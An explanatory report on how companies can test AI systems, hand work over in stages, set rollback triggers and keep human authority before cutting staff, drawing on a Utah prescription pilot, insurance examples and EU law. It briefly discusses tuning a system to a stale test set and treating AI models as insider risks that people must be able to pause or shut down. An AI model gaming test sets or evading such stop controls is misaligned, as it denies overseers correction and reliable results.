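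In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI can handle that category alone, and 10 percent of later interactions get further scrutiny, Fortune (2026) reports. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the rule differently, with the first 250 patients reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

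Before its AI began renewing prescriptions in Utah, Doctronic told the state that the AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Urgent care is a different job from renewing prescriptions, so the pilot's results are better evidence. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

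The AI's error rate may differ from its 9 percent disagreement rate, because two doctors might also disagree about a renewal. The pilot would be more informative if a second doctor judged some of the same cases without seeing the AI's answer. At 91 percent agreement, 250 reviews would produce about 22 disagreements, and a gate has to set the maximum acceptable number in advance. By the rule of three, 250 reviews with no dangerous renewal would show only that such renewals are probably rarer than 1.2 percent, which still allows up to 240 in every 20,000.

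### When to test again

A company has to test again when the system or the cases it handles change, because the old result no longer applies, as happened with the eating disorder chatbot Tessa. Chatrath and colleagues keep the full record of each test, so a company doesn't have to repeat the whole test after every change.

| What changed | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| The target, the cost of review or the estimate of how well reviewers do | Recalculate the policy from the saved results |
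| The definition of a correct answer | Grade the saved work again, if the records contain everything the new definition needs |
| The AI model, its instructions, tools or software | Run the AI on the cases again and check the new policy |
| The kinds of cases | Collect new cases and repeat the test |

The quickest useful check of a new model version is to run it on the saved cases and have staff review every answer that changed. An update that corrects 20 old errors and introduces 10 new ones improves the average, but the company should find out whether any of the 10 are severe. The company also needs some new cases each time, because developers can gradually tune a system to an old set.

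Changes in the cases are easier to miss because the software stays the same. In the storm example, the AI got 2.9 percent of claims wrong when 5 percent of them involved a dispute over the cause of damage. If an unusual flood raised that share to 15 percent, the error rate would rise to 4.7 percent (0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2). The insurer could predict this from its original test if that test included enough disputed claims. If a kind of claim was missing from the test, the insurer would have no error rate for it, and people should decide those claims until it has one.

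Chatrath and colleagues don't specify how to monitor an AI in use or what should trigger a new test. An organization could compare each month's mix of cases with the mix in the test and have staff recheck a random sample of the AI's decisions. With a sample of 100 a month, staff would notice a jump in errors from 3 to 20 percent at once, but a rise from 3 to 5 percent could take many months to detect.

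### The objection that testing costs too much

This procedure suits hospitals but may be excessive for a chatbot that tells customers when a parcel will arrive, because small risks need only small tests. If a wrong answer costs $20 to fix and the AI saves $2.85 per question, a random sample of 100 answers may be enough. An AI that got five of them wrong would probably have a true error rate below 12 percent, and the company would still save money at any rate below about 14 percent.

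A job that looks low-stakes can still include dangerous cases, as the insurance helpline's did. The company can find them in an afternoon by asking experienced staff what the worst outcome of each kind of question would be. It then knows which questions need the larger test.

Testing also costs less than one might expect from the number of cases. A company can run the AI alongside its staff for a few weeks without acting on its answers, using the staff's ordinary work as the human baseline. If the two agree on 95 percent of 3,000 cases, experts need to examine only the 150 disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, in case both were wrong. Even if two people each spent five minutes on every case, the work would cost about $16,500 at $33 an hour. The insurer expected to save $570,000 a year and would collect 3,000 questions in less than a week.

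Waiting for better evidence can also harm patients. Utah started its pilot partly because some patients struggle to find a doctor who can renew a prescription, and they may go without their medicine in the meantime. The state lets the AI work under review from the first day, which helps those patients while the state collects evidence.

The objection is strongest for small companies. A company that handles 2,000 claims a year would need 18 months to collect 3,000, and by then it would probably be using a different model. It can pool cases with similar companies or test only the kinds of claim where a mistake could cause severe harm. If neither is possible, it can give the AI the simple claims and have a person decide the rest.

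## Reducing staff in stages, and who can enforce the conditions

An AI that passes a test on a company's own cases is ready to start taking work. But the test can't show how many customers will come back with the same problem, how many will appeal, or how much time staff will need for the cases the AI hands over. A company learns these things only by using the AI. The second deployment gate, for dismissals, should therefore depend on months of live results, collected while the company still employs the people who could take the work back.

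### Four stages

A company can hand over work in four stages:

- Shadow: the AI answers every case, but the company only records its answers. Staff do the work as before.
- Drafting: the AI writes a draft and an employee decides what to send.
- Partial: the AI handles a share of the cases alone and staff handle the rest.
- Majority: the AI handles most cases and passes the others to staff.

The table gives example limits for an insurer. Dismissals come only after the company meets the conditions for the majority stage.

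| Stage | Move on when | Go back a stage when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The AI passes the test, including the limit on severe errors | – |
| Drafting | Staff catch at least 80% of planted errors, and the unedited drafts would still pass the test | The override rate halves and staff also catch fewer planted errors |
| Partial, 20% of cases | Repeat contacts are less than 3 points above the staff's, and customers win no more appeals | Repeat contacts are more than 5 points above the staff's |
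| Majority, 80% of cases | After a full period, severe errors are no more common than the staff's and overtime is under 5% of hours | Severe errors reach a set number, or overtime stays above 10% for a month |

In the partial stage, the company should choose the AI's cases at random, so that any difference in results comes from the AI and not from easier cases. Suppose 12 percent of the staff's customers come back and 15 percent of the AI's do. The company needs about 2,000 cases from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A helpline with 200,000 questions a year would collect the AI's 2,000 in under three weeks. Appeals take longer, because if claimants have six months to appeal, the company won't know how many of June's refusals were overturned until at least December.

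Overtime in the majority stage is useful only if the company tests the staff cut before making it. Suppose a helpline has 20 staff and expects to need eight. It can give the other 12 different work, such as clearing a backlog, and see whether the eight can cope. If they can't, the company can call some of the 12 back the same day.

The rehearsal should include the busiest part of the year, which for a home insurer is the storm season. Commonwealth Bank relied on a few weeks of results and was misled.

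Companies have little evidence on where to set such limits. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes a similar system of stages and thresholds for tracking how far staff have taken up AI tools. Young says his thresholds need testing against real results, since he has tried them only on simulated employees. He measures teams instead of individuals, because scoring each person would turn the system into surveillance. Almog's experiment suggests that override rates should be measured by team too.

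### When to go back

A trigger has to distinguish an AI that makes too many severe errors from one that has had bad luck. Suppose the AI handles 40,000 helpline questions a quarter. If it makes severe errors at the same rate as the staff did, one in 20,000 questions, the company should expect two a quarter, compared with ten if its true rate is one in 4,000.

A trigger of six severe errors in a quarter would go off by chance about 2 percent of the time with the good AI and would catch the bad one about 93 percent of the time. But if the company discovers only half of the errors, the same trigger would catch the bad AI only 38 percent of the time. Lowering the trigger to four errors would raise that to 73 percent without more false alarms. The company should also investigate each severe error at once and have staff answer that kind of question until the company finds the cause.

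Taking work back from the AI requires people who can do it, so staff should leave in stages. In the helpline example, 12 people are no longer needed. If four leave first, the remaining eight could still take back two thirds of the AI's work. If those eight then leave in two groups of four, three and six months later, the company pays about $150,000 more in wages than if all 12 had left at once, but it has two more chances to catch a problem while there are still people to take over. Some of the 12 will also leave for other jobs, so fewer will have to be dismissed.

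### The value of waiting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that fast AI progress can be a reason to wait before cutting staff. The model treats the decision as a real option, which means that being free to decide later has value in itself. Keeping staff for longer still costs money, and it can seem more wasteful the faster AI improves.

A company in the model can deploy an AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying has a large cost that the company can't recover, but it earns money immediately. A pilot costs little and earns nothing, but the company learns how to use AI well. If the company waits, it spends nothing and learns nothing. In the next period, companies that piloted or waited see how good AI has become and deploy only if that would be profitable.

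A company that deployed early may benefit from only part of the improvement, because its system is built around the old model. Tewari calls this part ρ. The value of deploying now is

A × k × m − I + δ × A × (k + d) × [m + ρ × (μ − m)]

where A is the importance of the task, k is the company's skill with AI, d is what it learns from deploying, m is how good AI is now, μ is how good it is expected to become, I is the unrecoverable cost and δ discounts future income. In one example, A and m are 1, k is 0.8, d is 0.2, I is 2, δ is 0.95, μ is 1.8 and ρ is 0.2. Deploying is then worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1 × 1.16 = −0.098, a loss. The results for this and three other cases are:

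| Expected quality of AI (now 1) | Improvement an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When an early system captures only 20 percent of the improvement, raising the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying now and 0.609 to the value of a pilot. Faster progress therefore makes AI more attractive but makes immediate commitment less attractive relative to a pilot. If the company can easily swap in new models, deploying now is best. Greater uncertainty about future AI also favors pilots and waiting, because a company that has not committed can decline to deploy it if it disappoints.

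The unrecoverable cost in this model is for installing the AI and redesigning the work around it. Tewari doesn't model dismissals, but they are also hard to undo, so the same reasoning can be extended to them. Suppose a cut saves $1 million a year for three years if the AI works. If the AI fails, the company loses L million dollars on rehiring and lost customers. The alternative is to keep the staff during a six-month trial that costs $100,000, and to cut only if the AI works. Cutting now is better only if the chance that the AI works is above

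(L − 0.1) / (L + 0.5)

The company needs to be more than 76 percent sure that a cut will work if failure would cost $2 million, 89 percent if it would cost $5 million, and 40 percent if it would cost $500,000. Klarna used contractors, so a failed cut would in effect have cost it relatively little.

Tewari's numbers illustrate his model and are not estimates of real returns. The model leaves out harm to customers and includes competition only as a fixed cost of delay. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by what he writes about. His advice to start pilots early suits companies that sell AI, but his advice to commit late doesn't. He also asks companies to say which results would lead them to deploy and which would lead them to end the pilot. He warns that without such a rule, a pilot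 can become a permanent expense.

### Who should decide

The manager who gets credit for the savings should not judge whether the AI has met the conditions. That manager can run the trial in a quiet month or count every closed case as solved, and may still believe the result. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the savings, such as a chief risk officer or a hospital's medical director, should decide instead. That person and the staff's representatives should get the results directly from the systems that record them.

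An independent decision-maker can also be too cautious. A risk officer may lose their job over a disaster but will rarely be punished for a delay, even if the AI would have made fewer errors than the staff. If the AI meets the limits set in advance, the officer should have to approve the next stage within two weeks or explain the refusal in writing.

Someone also needs the power to stop the AI at any moment. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful employees, who can make mistakes or be compromised. He wants an authorized person always to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. The controls on what a model can do should sit outside the model, and no model should be the only check on its own work. Every important action should leave a record that people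 can read and nobody can alter.

These records matter when someone uses the power to stop an agent. If an employee shuts an agent down after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded it, the next person to open the case may pay again unless a log shows the payment.

Nadella's essay is about security rather than staffing, and Microsoft sells the kind of security software he recommends. But staffing determines whether someone with the power to stop an AI can use it. If nobody is left to do the work, stopping the AI leaves customers without an answer, so the authorized person will hesitate.

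Nadella repeated the argument in November at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney. Neely (2026) comments in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that a bank does not let an analyst approve payments just because the analyst is brilliant. How capable someone is and what they may do are separate questions, and different people answer them. Neely thinks most companies answer both with a single click when they deploy AI. A register that lists what each AI may do, and who approved it, would keep the two questions separate.

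### Consultation and lawsuits

Internal rules bind a company only as long as its executives want them to. Outside pressure has produced results in some of the disputes from earlier sections, at very different speeds:

| Dispute | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Sector Union and Commonwealth Bank | About four weeks | The bank withdrew 45 redundancies |
| Moffatt and Air Canada | 15 months from the chatbot's answer to the ruling | About C$812 for one customer |
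| Michigan's false fraud findings | About seven years from the first lawsuit to the 2022 settlement | $20 million, in addition to refunds |
| Lokken's estate and UnitedHealth | At least four years from lawsuit to trial | None yet |

Consultation was fastest because the people who objected were doing the work and could see that calls were rising. They also acted before the bank had lost the staff. Consultation is weaker where no union or law supports it. EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies and try to reach an agreement, while US federal law generally requires only 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A union can also notice overwork more easily than wrong answers, because customers seldom report errors to the staff's representatives.

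Courts can force a company to hand over documents and pay for harm, but they act late. When staff sue over dismissals, judges usually look at how the employer chose whom to dismiss, not at whether the AI can do the job. If an employer selects people for redundancy fairly, replacing them with an AI tool is not in itself unfair dismissal, according to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cites an Irish case about a TikTok employee.

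A US case over Meta's layoffs also concerns how workers were selected. The plaintiffs say AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave, and that Meta used the scores to decide whom to dismiss. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in July the judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the claims. Even a victory for the plaintiffs would not establish whether Meta's AI can do their work.

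### Rules on coverage decisions

Health insurance has more specific rules. Since 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances. Guidance from that year allows insurers to use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but not to end care based on the prediction alone. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of ending care in much this way.

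California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It bars state-regulated health insurers from letting AI refuse or delay care as unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision. Insurers must also review their tools' performance periodically. The law does little for people in Medicare Advantage plans, because federal Medicare law generally overrides state rules for those plans.

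Both sets of rules specify who must decide, which regulators and patients can check. They don't set a maximum error rate or a minimum time per case. An insurer could therefore have a doctor sign each refusal and still get many of them wrong, as the doctors' results in the review experiments suggest. Regulators could largely address this by requiring independent rechecks of random samples.

### The EU AI Act

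The EU's AI Act contains the broadest duties for companies that use AI, but most of the relevant ones don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to inform people about certain AI systems, including chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as credit checks, hiring and public benefits |
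| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Latest date for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties that began in August 2026 concern transparency. A helpline has to make clear that the caller is dealing with an AI, but it does not have to disclose how often the AI is wrong.

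The duties due in December 2027 resemble parts of a staged rollout. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system to have people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The company must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. The duty to suspend use is a legal version of a trigger, but it doesn't require the company to keep enough staff to work without the system.

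Many of the uses in earlier sections probably fall outside these duties. Software that decides on public benefits, like Michigan's, would count as high-risk, but a customer service chatbot generally would not. For insurers, the Act's duty to assess effects on people's rights covers risk assessment and pricing in health and life insurance, according to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, which does not list claims handling.

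The Act also leaves a gap for early adopters. If a company starts using a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2030 in any case. A company that hurries to deploy may therefore face fewer obligations than one that tests carefully and starts in 2028. The size of the gap will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

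The Act gives staff little protection when AI takes over their work. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but the Act doesn't require consultation. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) describes how EU data protection law and newer rules govern managers who use AI to make decisions. Those rules do more for a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm than for a support agent who loses their job to a chatbot.

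Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, includes a provision that allows national laws and collective agreements to go further in protecting workers. A union could use this provision to negotiate a staged rollout with limits like those in the first table, and then enforce those limits as part of the agreement.

Cuts have continued during the delay. Littler's *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the share of European employers cutting jobs because of AI rose from 13 to 28 percent. Littler, a law firm that advises employers, surveyed nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and human resources leaders in August and September. The survey doesn't show whether the delay caused the increase or how many of those employers had tested their AI.

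China announced 18 measures in October to prepare for job losses from AI. Legouge (2026) compares them with French protections in *La Chine veut freiner les licenciements liés à l'IA* and asks whether companies can replace employees without proving the productivity gains they promise. None of the American or EU rules above requires that proof before a dismissal.

### Directors and insurers

Company directors who cut staff recklessly may breach their legal duty to act in the company's best interests, but shareholder lawsuits over such breaches are "extraordinarily rare", according to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which compares several common-law countries. Judges are reluctant to second-guess business decisions, and shareholders struggle to get a case into court. Employees have even fewer ways to enforce the duty.

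The paper describes one situation in which a challenge could succeed. An audit finds problems with an AI system after a trial in one division. The director who chairs the technology committee knows this but doesn't tell the board, which then approves a wider rollout. A court could find that the director had not acted in good faith. Sending test results straight to the board makes such concealment harder, and makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know.

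Insurers could enforce conditions through prices. Suppose the company that runs the helpline buys cover for claims over wrong answers. If the helpline makes one severe error in every 4,000 questions, it makes 50 a year. If one affected customer in four wins $20,000 from the company, the expected cost to its insurer is $250,000 a year. With one error in 20,000, the cost is $50,000. An insurer that asked for test results could charge a more reliable company far less. But the premium would not reflect the three quarters of the losses that customers bear themselves.

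The evidence on AI insurance is mostly theoretical. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of 300 companies over 300 days, with a language model making each company's decisions. By the end, 84 percent of the companies had adopted AI when insurance was available, compared with 75 percent when it was not. Averaged across three runs, the number of bankruptcies was 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without it.

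The simulation shows how insurance could make companies more willing to use AI. It held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insurance would make companies more careful or lead them to take more risks because someone else pays. If they take more risks, wider cover could increase the harm to customers unless insurers also insist on tests and inspect the results.

### Objections to gates

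Gates cost large companies less per case. The test described earlier, in which two people check 3,000 cases, costs about $16,500. That is 8 cents per question for a helpline with 200,000 questions a year and more than $8 per claim for a company with 2,000. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act partly because of a similar concern about the burden on smaller businesses. They replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with one to support their learning.

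Besides pooling test cases, small companies can ask an outside accountant to make the decision. A mistaken cut can hurt them more because they have fewer people to spare. A company that dismisses two of its three claims handlers loses most of what it knows about its claims.

Gates can also delay AI that is better than the staff. If the helpline's AI made only half as many severe errors as the staff, a nine-month rollout could cost up to $500,000 in savings and leave about four more customers with a $20,000 loss. The partial stage recovers some of this because the AI already answers a fifth of the questions. Companies can recover more by ending each stage once they have enough cases instead of on a fixed date, and by keeping the drafting stage short where errors do little harm. The rehearsal through the busy season should be the last part they shorten, because it covers the decision that is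 hardest to undo.

Raposo (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, saying that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The slow preparation of technical standards gives her argument some support. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, published one standard in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. A company that wanted to comply early would have had little official guidance. A gate that a company designs for its own cases doesn't depend on these standards, but it also has no legal force.

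The objection that gates become paperwork is the hardest to answer, because a company can meet every limit without making customers safer. It can reduce repeat contacts by hiding its phone number, and appeals by making the form longer. Checking one measure against another helps. If repeat contacts fall, the company can call a random sample of customers who did not contact it again and ask whether they still have the problem.

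A company can also test the gate by submitting an older model known to make more errors. If that model passes, the limits are too loose or nobody is checking the results. An outside auditor could run the same test without warning, and would learn more from it than from reading the company's policy.
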